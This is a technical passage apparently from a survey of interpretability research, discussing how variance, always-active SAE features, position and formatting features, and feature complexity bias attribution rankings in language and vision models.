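Researchers often simplify a layer by keeping only its top principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. Someone studying the two-component version would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

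The bias also affects representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less like each other than like a network that computed only easy ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that two networks with fully matching representations can support the same tasks, but that networks can support the same tasks without having matching representations. A high but imperfect similarity score is much weaker evidence that two networks support the same tasks, because a hard task may depend on the part that doesn't match.

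How strongly a network represents a feature can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the first network's activations, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were good predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. The easy feature's dominance is therefore a real property of the network, though it is weak evidence of how much the original outputs depended on each feature.

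In the last of these tests, the researchers pushed the network's activity along the difference between its typical activity with a feature present and with it absent. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input, and changed its answers about the other feature only when the push was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller push than flipping the answer about the easy one.

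### Strength, sensitivity and use

The weaker feature is easier to flip because its weight is larger. A feature's contribution to an output is its activity times its weight. Suppose the easy feature moves the activations by 3.16 in either direction from their average and the hard one moves them by 1, so that their variances are 10 and 1, the same ratio as in the experiment. If the network is equally confident in both answers, the hard feature's weight must be 3.16 times as large.

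A ranking by activity or variance then puts the easy feature first, while a ranking by gradient puts the hard one first. Attribution from an average baseline gives both 3.16, because the differences in activity and weight cancel. They cancel less exactly in the real network, but the example shows why a score that multiplies activity by weight need not have the same bias.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general version for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer, then for any invertible matrix $Q$

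$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)x$$

Multiplying a hidden feature by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the feature's variance 100 times as large. Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing its answers. Trained networks probably have less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues also show that a network needs a representation that reflects its task to tolerate noise in its weights, but not to tolerate noise in its inputs alone.

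The 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues gives homomorphic encryption as a more extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information that no ordinary analysis of its internal states would find. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason networks use more readable formats.

A network can also represent information that it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. The word "bias" is debatable here, because differences in how strongly features are represented partly reflect real differences between the computations. Lampinen and colleagues accept this point but reply that the conclusions researchers draw from these differences are still biased.

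### Which rankings inherit the bias

Rankings by activation size or by principal component inherit the bias directly. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) shows how misleading variance can be in language models. In the final layer of GPT-2, two directions hold 90 percent of the variance, yet removing the variation along them had almost no effect on predictions. Quemy then pushed the activations by the same distance along different directions and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions that Quemy's method identified as most important to the output.

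GPT-2's top two directions are probably not simple features like the copied bit. Their activity barely correlates with position or token frequency, and Quemy thinks they are the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, by contrast, an output did depend on the dominant feature. The mismatch between a direction's variance and how much the network uses it therefore has more than one cause, and it doesn't always occur. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance is spread over many more directions, and choosing directions by variance preserved the predictions about as well as choosing them by their effect on the output.

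*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes an artificial agent that had to stop at the right location. Its sixth principal component held only 4.1 percent of the variance, but holding that component fixed cut performance without a cue by 93 percent. The first, second and fourth components were also necessary, so the agent needed both strong directions and a weak one.

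Dictionaries inherit this bias. Lampinen and colleagues argue that SAEs favour high-variance features because they are trained to reduce squared reconstruction error. They did not test this, but in their network, an SAE that missed the hard feature would leave about 5 percent of the variance unexplained, while one that missed the easy feature would leave over 50 percent. An SAE could therefore explain 95 percent of the variance without representing the hard feature, and no attribution method could then rank that feature.

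The pressure to keep few features active can make this worse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a penalty on total activity suppresses signals spread over many dimensions and keeps compact cues that occur alongside them. If the feature directions are perpendicular, a penalty of 0.2 shrinks every activity by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. A cue with a size of 1 on one feature shrinks to 0.8, while a signal with the same total variance, spread over 100 features at 0.1 each, disappears.

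It isn't clear how often complex features are spread out like this. Lampinen and colleagues suggest in the follow-up that a complex feature is spread over more dimensions because it can be encoded in several ways, but in their earlier experiments they found that information about hard features was concentrated in fewer units.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful features either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares many SAEs trained on the same model. The best SAE for steering left 6.7 percent of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the best one for reconstruction.

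Scores based on the output can avoid much of the bias. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The sensitivity ranking had almost no correlation with the features' average activity (0.07).

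Ablation confirmed that the two rankings measure different things. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random features. The difference was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, where removing slightly larger sets changed 12.2 and 8.5 percent of answers, respectively. Activity was still useful, since choosing the probe's features by alignment and activity together raised the share of changed answers from 6.1 to 17.6 percent.

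An output-based score can still pick up the bias from the dictionary it is applied to. In the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, about 1 percent of the features in use jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, but these features accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation damage.

Switching to a score that ignores variance would cause a different problem, because counting every direction equally would fill the analysis with noise, as Lampinen and colleagues point out in the follow-up. The easy-and-hard network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect its answers.

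They also warn that interventions test only the candidate features a researcher already has, which usually come from methods that favour strong features. Intervening on a strong feature can also overwhelm a weaker one that normally contributes to the same behaviour, making the strong feature look like the only cause. They suggest starting from a full description of the behaviour and looking for the parts that the known features fail to explain. In the two-output network, the easy feature would leave one output entirely unexplained, so a researcher would know to keep looking. But nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours to check against.

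## Position, punctuation and always-active features in language models

A language model needs some information for almost every prediction, such as how far it is into a sentence. The features that carry this information are active on a large share of tokens, so they can often add to an attribution score. Sun and colleagues used public SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer to study whether always-active features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, come from the model or from how researchers train SAEs.

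### The retraining test

Some features in most SAEs fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, although SAE training is supposed to produce features that are rarely active. Some researchers suspected that these frequent features were by-products of training and added penalties to remove them.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took the always-active features of an SAE at layer 25 and found the subspace they span, which is the set of all weighted combinations of their directions. They removed the part of the model's activations in that subspace and trained a new SAE on the rest. If training itself created always-active features, the new SAE should have had many of them, but it had almost none. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of less active features, the new SAE still had many always-active ones. The result was the same with a dictionary twice as large. The number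 of always-active features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

The test shows that always-active features depend on a particular subspace of the model's activations, but not that the model uses that subspace or that each feature in it is meaningful on its own. Suppose the model tracks each token's position in its sentence and in its paragraph. An SAE could give each signal its own feature or learn two features that each mix both signals. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, and pressure to keep features inactive hardly favours either, because both signals are nearly always present. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect that some always-active features are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. SAEs from different training runs could find the same subspace but divide it into different features, which may partly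 explain why Delisle and Tan found that top-ranked features change between runs.

### Opposite-facing pairs

Many always-active features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have negative activity, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two features, one for each sign. If the quantity is −3, the feature for negative values has an activity of 3 and the other is off.

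Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each feature $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $e$ is a feature's encoder direction and $d$ is its decoder direction. Opposite directions have a cosine of −1, so a perfectly opposite pair scores 1. Two identical features would also score 1, but the researchers checked for duplicates and found none. Most features active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, and always-active features also tended to score highly in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different design.

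A single quantity can take up two places in a ranked list, with one feature for each direction of the signal. Ablating one feature removes the signal only when it points in that feature's direction, so the two entries need to be read together.

### Six kinds of always-active feature

Sun and colleagues sorted the features with automatic tests.

| Kind | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
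| Context-binding | whichever idea is current in the text | steering changes the topic in the expected direction in over 75% of changed cases |
| Entropy-regulating | how uncertain the next prediction is | over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where the final readout barely responds |
| First-letter | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first character |
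| Part-of-speech | whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | prediction score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | the direction with the most variance | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The thresholds are judgement calls, and a few features pass more than one test. The six kinds cover less than half of the always-active features, so most remain unexplained.

Early layers have most of the part-of-speech features and the features for position in a sentence or paragraph, middle layers have context-binding features, and the last layers have first-letter and entropy-regulating features. The share of always-active features is stable through the middle of the model and rises in the last two layers. Rankings for the same behaviour at different layers could therefore have quite different low-level features at the top.

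### Position features

To find position features, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For every always-active feature, they measured how far the activation vector extended along the feature's direction at each token. They used this value instead of the SAE's activity because the direction might encode position even where the SAE sets the feature to zero. They correlated this value with the distances from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text.

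The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. A feature that always rises with distance scores 1, even if it rises quickly at first and slowly later, and one that always falls scores −1. They set the threshold at 0.4 in either direction because the features beyond it stood clearly apart from the rest.

Features for position in the sentence and paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Sentence and paragraph position are hard to separate, because a line break often follows a full stop.

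A feature with a correlation of 0.4 may also respond to other things. One sentence-position feature in layer 5 activates at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. A paragraph-position feature in the same layer was unaffected by extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph breaks. Recognizing topic sentences and real paragraph breaks takes more than counting tokens since the last line break, so some position features are less low-level than their name suggests.

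Researchers had already found position features in GPT-2 small in 2024. The input to that model's first layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so they could run an SAE on every possible combination. They averaged each feature's activity over all tokens at each position and found only about 50 position features among roughly 24,000. Most were active only over a short range of positions. Gemma 2 doesn't add a position vector to its input, so it must compute its position features in other ways.

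In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found more abstract position features that fire at particular places in a list, whatever the items are.

### Features that change the model's confidence

The entropy-regulating features are probably the best evidence that an always-active feature can matter without having a readable meaning. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and is low when one token has most of the probability.

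The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final activation vector into a score for every token. Its singular value decomposition, $W_U = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, orders the directions of the activation space by how strongly they affect the scores. The last few directions barely affect the scores and form a near-nullspace, but a substantial part of the activation vector's length lies there.

Sun and colleagues calculated what fraction of each feature's encoder direction lay along the last ten of these directions. At layer 25, this fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of features. Of the rest, 75 percent were always-active, and these made up 40 percent of all always-active features in that SAE. Their activity on text was hard to interpret, and they mostly promoted odd tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

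These features can affect predictions through normalisation. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the activation vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the part in the near-nullspace has length 4. The two are perpendicular, so the whole vector has length 5. If the model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 1.2, the leading token has a probability of 77 percent. Removing the near-nullspace part cuts the vector's length to 3, so the model divides by a smaller number and the difference grows to 2.0. This raises the leading token's probability to 88 percent, even though the removed part had no direct effect on either score.

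The researchers tested this by fixing the activations along each feature's direction at a constant value and measuring the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens. They used one feature from each pair and compared the results with those for 50 randomly chosen features. Some of the near-nullspace features changed entropy much more than the random ones did, and removing one pair made the model more confident. They then repeated the ablation of that pair with normalisation frozen, so that the model divided by the same number as before. Entropy then changed much less, so most of the effect had passed through normalisation.

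Removing any large component changes the vector's length, so the frozen test shows how the ablation takes effect but does not prove that the model uses this direction to control its confidence. The pair's activity also rises and falls with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is stronger evidence for such control. Ablating other near-nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that they might serve a different function.

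A feature like this could get a high attribution score on almost any confident answer, since it affects how strongly the model favours whichever token is most likely. The score would be correct, but it would explain little about why the model favoured that token.

### Context, letters and parts of speech

The context-binding features are harder to test because their meaning changes from text to text. Sun and colleagues gave the model a passage and collected the phrases on which each feature in an opposite-facing pair was active. They then steered the model towards one feature or the other, and a second language model judged which set of phrases the continuation resembled. Of the continuations that switched from one set to the other or went from unclear to clear, 81.5 percent moved in the expected direction for one pair in layer 13, and 76.5 percent for another in layer 12.

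For the pairs with the best results, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it compared the continuation with phrases from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 percent when the phrases came from other passages. The features therefore seem to take their meaning from the passage, although they may stand for something more general that neither the researchers nor the judge recognized.

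The labels for these features can be misleading. When a language model labelled one feature from examples in a single text, its labels included mentions of a particular rock band and of a particular book series. When the examples came from several texts, it produced labels such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". A researcher who saw only the label about lists in a ranking would probably mistake the feature for a formatting feature.

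The first-letter features affect the next token. Sun and colleagues identified them by multiplying each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and looking at which tokens it raised or lowered most. They found 114 at layer 25, of which only 21 were always-active. One feature mainly affects tokens beginning with R and is active on 16 percent of tokens, enough to count as always-active. A similar but narrower feature, for tokens beginning with "br", is active on only 0.6 percent and would not count.

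Of the part-of-speech groups, content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) best predicted feature activity. Whether a token was a content word predicted the activity of many early-layer features with a score of about 0.8. Narrower groups, such as verbs alone, did worse.

One pair of features mostly reconstructs the first principal component. The pair's purpose is unclear, and changing the SAE's size or the number of features it allows to be active did not remove the pair. The other always-active features did not align closely with that component, so high variance alone does not explain why they are so active.

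### How so few features can matter on every token

The 21 first-letter features are 20 percent of the always-active features at layer 25, which implies about 105 always-active features in total, or only 0.6 percent of the dictionary. But each is active on at least 10 percent of tokens, so an average of at least ten are active per token.

Suppose 64 features are active on each token, as in most of Delisle and Tan's SAEs. The 105 always-active features would make up at least a sixth of these on average, and each of the other 16,000 or so features would be active on about 0.3 percent of tokens on average. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an always-active feature would be active on at least 100 tokens, compared with about three for a typical rare feature. If a researcher ranks features by their total scores over the prompt, the rare feature would have to contribute more than 30 times as much each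 time it is active to rank equally.

A group of features can also have at least one member active on every token, even when no single feature is always active. GPT-2's position features could be such a group, because every token has a position. A feature that covers 5 positions in a 128-token text is active on about 4 percent of tokens, so it would pass a filter that removes features active on more than 10 percent.

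Whether a feature counts as always-active also depends on the text used to measure its activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for features that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens in one language but are specific to that language. Such a feature can be always-active in a ranking based on Korean text and rare in one based on English text.

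### What published rankings contain

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives the clearest figure for how many top-ranked features are low-level. The researchers tested the top 100 candidates for reasoning features in each combination of model, layer and dataset by inserting the tokens that most activated each candidate into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates became significantly more active, so individual tokens could at least partly explain them. That range includes features classed as only weakly token-driven. The candidates were also features that might have a general role in reasoning, which is not quite the same as having high attribution scores on particular answers.

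Formatting features can also dominate these rankings. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied whether models can tell a safety test from ordinary use. Most of the SAE features with the largest differences between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting. Some models' behaviour also depended on formatting. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.508 when both kinds of prompt came in both formats. Probes on the models' activations could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly after rewriting had pushed the models' answers below chance, so the activations held information beyond formatting.

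A low-level feature is sometimes a reasonable top result. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), two features from the first layer carried most of the signal for predicting how strongly a probe would classify a prompt as toxic. This is not surprising, because toxicity often depends on particular words. The same study found no comparable early features for truthfulness, where the relevant features were in the middle layers.

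Other rankings contain features that stay near the top whatever the task:

- Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ranked features by activity at the end of a prompt, with and without an instruction to write in lower case. Three of the top five were the same both times, and their labels concerned programming and health.
- The 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed by hand were each in a different layer, so the problem ran through much of the model.
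- *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data, found the same top four features in two sets of experiments with different models and datasets. The first was labelled "possessive 's", but there were no examples of its activity to check the label against. Another of the four fired on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's".

The method used to combine tokens also affects which features rank highest. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on activations averaged over a whole message. In one example, the ordinary SAE's top features by total activity covered only the outline structure and particular words, while the other SAE's features covered an enthusiastic technical style, creative writing, figurative language and neuroscience. Ranking the ordinary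 SAE's features by their highest activity instead did not help. On inspection, its features described the messages' high-level characteristics much less reliably than the other SAE's did.

### When a feature only looks low-level

Counts based on labels can overstate the share of low-level features. Arora and colleagues traced which neurons helped a Llama model add two numbers below 100. One neuron in layer 21 had an automatic label about the word "and" before lists, but its attribution score almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from all others. The neuron may well respond to "and" in ordinary text, but the label is little help in understanding its role in adding numbers.

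Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, found a similar case in Gemma 2 2B. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature peaked on the final "is", as a detector for that word would. Across five related prompts, it peaked on several small words, usually just before "capital". It was helping the model produce the word "capital".

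Xie's lower-case experiment is more surprising. Two features, whose labels concerned audio and punctuation, entered the top five only when the prompt included the instruction to write in lower case. Without the instruction, the model never wrote entirely in lower case. Steering with either feature made it do so in over 90 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent when Xie gave the instruction instead. Steering can produce effects that a feature doesn't normally have, but a researcher who discarded both features because of their labels would have missed their effect on lower-case writing.

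These cases make it hard to calculate from the available counts what share of top-ranked features are low-level. In Arora and colleagues' example about Dallas, 257 neurons had high attribution scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Birardi and Paulo's method placed 458 of 1,182 features for a similar prompt into groups such as "Texas" and "capital". The rest were not necessarily low-level, since some may have had poor labels or behaved inconsistently across prompts. None of these studies sorts a complete attribution ranking into positional, formatting, token-level and other features, so the claim that low-level features take up many of the top ranks still rests mainly on examples.

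Birardi and Paulo tested whether the most influential features determine the answer. They suppressed the features for one state and strengthened those for Texas to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states when they used their concept groups, but for only 6 when they instead chose the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of concept. Many of the most influential features probably help the model answer this type of question without determining which city it names.

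### Training artefacts or working parts

There is strong evidence that always-active features are not just training artefacts. The retraining test traces them to the model's activations, and the entropy and steering experiments show that some of their directions affect its output. These tests matter more than readable labels because, as Birardi and Paulo note, SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on trained networks and networks with random weights.

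In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) suggest that a feature that looks meaningless may still work by affecting attention in the next layer. They classed a feature as semantic if the tokens it most affected were closely related, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. They used the models' weights to estimate how each feature would affect attention in the next layer, either by changing which tokens a token attends to or by making other tokens more likely to attend to it. In most layers, the features that failed the semantic test had larger estimated effects than those that passed.

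Ablation supported these estimates. Removing features identified from the weights as shaping attention queries typically changed attention 43 to over 2,000 times as much as removing comparable features. But Liu and Deng did not separate always-active features from rare ones, and the pattern reversed in the early layers of a Llama model. Their results show that a feature can serve a function without having a readable meaning, but this is only indirect evidence that any particular always-active feature does.

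The artefact view could still be right about many individual features. Sun and colleagues could not explain most of the features they found, and they worked mostly with a single model when interpreting them. Some high ablation scores may also result from how an SAE divides a direction, as Delisle and Tan found. Sun and colleagues' entropy test partly avoids this problem because it fixes the activations along the whole direction instead of switching off one SAE feature.

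When an always-active feature ranks near the top, a researcher can check whether holding its whole direction fixed changes the output and whether a second SAE finds the same direction. If both are true, the feature probably reflects something the model uses. If the effect appears only when one SAE feature is switched off, the high rank may come from how that SAE divided the direction.

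## Colour, background and image position in vision models

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) scored 10,000 features of an image classifier on how much computation the network needs to detect each one and how much each contributes to the network's decisions. This comes close to sorting a complete attribution ranking by how low-level its entries are, which none of the language-model studies does.

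The classifier was a ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers built a dictionary of ten features per class from the last layer before the output. They used a form of matrix factorization that, like an SAE, turns each activation vector into a weighted sum of feature directions with no negative weights. Predictions from these sums matched the network's original predictions more than 99 percent of the time.

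### A score for complexity

If a network can detect a feature with little computation, a simple probe should be able to read that feature from an early layer. Fel and colleagues turned this idea into a number. At each of $n$ points along the network, they fitted a linear probe that predicts the feature's final value $z$ from the activations at that point. The complexity score is

$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \text{Var}(z)\,R^2_\ell$$

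where $R^2_\ell$ is the share of the variation in $z$ that the probe at point $\ell$ explains. With suitable scaling the variance is about 1, so $K$ is roughly 1 minus the average $R^2$. Suppose there are ten points. A blue-sky feature that every probe reads with an $R^2$ of 0.9 has a complexity of 0.1. A whisker feature that the first eight probes can't read at all, the ninth reads with an $R^2$ of 0.5 and the tenth reads perfectly has a complexity of 0.85.

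The score is based on V-information, which measures only the information that a limited decoder can extract. An encrypted photograph keeps all its information, but a linear probe could not read it. The score also assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy to read as it can. If the network holds a property in a form that is hard to decode and only makes it easy to decode in a later layer, the property will look more complex than it is.

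The researchers grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simplest features responded to sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of intermediate complexity responded to low-resolution images, trademarks and people, although ImageNet has no class for people in general. The most complex included features for ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

Simple features mostly reach the last layer through the ResNet's residual connections. Each block of the network adds something new to a copy of its own input:

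$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell(f_\ell(x))$$

For the 100 simplest features, the copied part held nearly all the relevant information after about the third block, so later blocks mostly passed it along. The 100 most complex features formed gradually in both parts. Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late a probe could read it.

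### Importance and simplicity

To measure importance, Fel and colleagues used the average size of gradient times activation:

$$\Gamma(z_i) = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}\, z_i\right|$$

Here $y$ is the score that the network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. Only one linear step separates these features from $y$, so the gradient is a fixed weight for each class, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives exactly what the feature adds to or subtracts from $y$. Curvature therefore causes no error, and integrated gradients and ablation to zero would give the same result.

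After one epoch (one pass through the training images), a feature's importance had no clear relationship with its complexity. After 90 epochs, the important features tended to be simple, including most of those that matter because they lower a class's score.

The top 1 percent of features by importance also became simpler during training, while the average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network finds shorter ways to compute the features it relies on most, and so moves them into earlier layers. But they extracted a new dictionary at each epoch, so the top 1 percent was not a fixed group. Its complexity could also have fallen because simple features replaced complex ones, without any feature becoming easier to compute.

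Complex features have low scores, but the network's performance still depends on them. It dropped noticeably when the researchers removed features, starting with the most complex. A thousand features that each add 0.01 to a class's score together add as much as one feature that adds 10, but none of them would appear near the top of a ranking.

### How far the score favours frequent features

The importance score uses a baseline of zero, and a feature's activity is never negative. For a given class, the score therefore equals the size of the feature's weight multiplied by the share of images in which the feature is active and by its average activity in those images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the more frequent of two features with the same weight will usually score higher, and that this might help explain why the most important features became simpler.

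Averaging scores over the whole dataset can strongly favour common features. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so a feature that occurs in only one class is active in at most about one image in 1,000. If grass appears in one image in ten, a grass feature scores about a hundred times higher than a class-specific feature that has the same weight and is equally strong when active. Averaging within one class would narrow this gap, because class-specific features are common within their class, as whiskers are in pictures of cats.

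An average baseline would reduce the advantage of features that are active in nearly every image. Suppose a feature has activity $a$ in a share $p$ of images and zero in the rest. Its average activity is $pa$, and its average distance from that value is $2p(1-p)a$. With a zero baseline, a feature active in 90 percent of images scores 90 times as high as an equally weighted one active in 1 percent. With an average baseline, the ratio falls to about 9. The frequent feature still scores higher because it varies across more images.

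Rare features may also get a higher complexity score, regardless of how much computation they need, because $K$ includes the feature's variance. If a feature's activity is 1 in one image out of 100 and zero in the rest, its variance is about 0.01, so its complexity can't fall below 0.99 even if every probe reads it perfectly. The researchers expect variances near 1, which would avoid the problem, but any rare feature with a much lower variance would look both complex and unimportant.

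These effects probably do not explain the whole result. They should have made simple features look important after one epoch too, unless the features' frequencies changed a lot afterwards. Simple features are also useful to the network because they varied less when the researchers added noise to the images and were stored more redundantly across units. And frequency did not explain the similar bias in Lampinen and colleagues' controlled experiments, although that evidence concerns strength, not importance. Comparing simple and complex features of equal frequency would show how much of the relationship remains.

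Another possible problem is that a feature can raise the scores of all classes together. If a grass feature adds 3 to the score for "cow" and 2.9 to the average class score, it does little to make "cow" the answer, but gradient times activation counts the full 3. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting the average score of all classes from the target's score, which leaves 0.1. It also subtracts each feature's median activation over the dataset from its activation. Like an average baseline, this mainly lowers the attribution scores of features that are nearly always active.

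That study covers vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of patches and process each patch as a token. The researchers labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand across all the layers of three models. The features were mainly colours and lines in the early layers, and objects and their parts in the later ones. The study's explanations of a decision include the most important features from every layer, so they will usually contain colours and edges whatever the image shows. A feature's complexity also depends on the network. Curves were among the most complex features in the ResNet50, but one of these transformers already had detectors for curves at particular angles in its second layer.

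### One dictionary, three tasks

Studying one classifier can't show whether a feature that adds little to its decisions would matter for another task. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures and that other researchers use for many purposes. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features, which they call concepts, and allowed 8 to be active on each token. To make the dictionary more stable between training runs, they required every direction to be a mixture of activation vectors that the model produces.

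They then examined linear readouts for three tasks: naming the object, dividing the image into regions (segmentation) and estimating depth. If $Z$ holds the concepts' activities, $D$ their directions and $W$ the readout's weights, the importance of each concept is

$$\mathbb{E}(Z)\,W', \qquad W' = D W^{\top}$$

This score is the concept's average activity multiplied by its weight, which is how much the readout responds to the concept's direction. Like the ResNet50 score, it favours frequent concepts. But for a fixed set of images, average activity is the same for every task, so any difference between the three rankings comes from the weights. Suppose an edge concept has an average activity of 0.02 and an ear concept 0.001. With weights of 5 and 1 for segmentation, they score 0.1 and 0.001. With weights of 0.1 and 8 for naming the object, they score 0.002 and 0.008, and the ear concept moves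 to the top.

The real rankings differed similarly. All of the top 50 concepts for segmentation followed the outlines of objects. Outlines are most of what a segmentation model has to find, though someone asking why a model called an animal a fox might skip an outline detector as boring.

Fel and colleagues altered images to remove or keep particular cues and measured how the 100 concepts most relevant to depth responded. Many fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and soft changes in light, and to abrupt changes in fine detail. The last group resembles the blurred-background detectors among the ResNet50's simplest features. Blur rarely helps to name an object, but it helps to judge distance, because a camera blurs things at some distances more than others.

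Classification used a much larger part of the dictionary, probably because it has far more possible outputs. For many classes, one of the top few concepts was active almost everywhere except on the object. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts. The one for rabbits disappeared when they removed the rabbit from the image, although a heat map of its activity would suggest that the model recognizes rabbits by the grass around them. They interpret these concepts as a kind of learned negation, meaning roughly that the object is in the picture but not here. A simpler explanation is that attention copies information about the object to the surrounding patches. Under either explanation, a researcher who dismissed such a concept as background would lose part of the model's evidence for the object.

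High activity is a poor guide to which of these concepts are useful for a task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Strengthening all of an image's active SAE features raised accuracy on one set of small photographs from 64.0 to 68.1 percent. Using the true labels of similar images to choose which features to strengthen raised it to 85.4 percent. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features most useful for reconstruction need not be the most useful for the task. The size of the gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because another steering method with access to the same labels reached 84.1 percent.

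### Position, lighting and blur

Three of DINOv2's 32,000 concepts were active across the whole dataset, though only weakly. They encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. By comparison, the average concept is active on 0.025 percent of tokens, since each token has 8 active concepts. The three position concepts are the closest equivalent to the always-active features that Sun and colleagues found in language models. Like those features, some of DINOv2's concepts come in opposite pairs, such as left and right or white shirts and black shirts.

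Position information changes form through the network. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders to identify each patch's place in the grid. The decoders were almost perfect up to the eighth layer, and then their accuracy collapsed. Across the layers, the position signal also shrank from many dimensions to about two, which probably correspond to horizontal and vertical position. The model seems to start with a separate code for each location and end with something like a pair of coordinates.

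In the early layers of the transformer studied in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, position features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. A feature for a single row would pass a 10 percent density filter, as GPT-2's position features would, but a late-layer feature for the left half of the image would not.

Image position is always present in DINOv2's late activations but does not dominate them. Within a single image, it lines up mostly with the third to fifth principal components of the patches' activations. Coloured maps of the top components change smoothly across an object, and they still did after the researchers removed the position signal, so position alone does not explain the smoothness.

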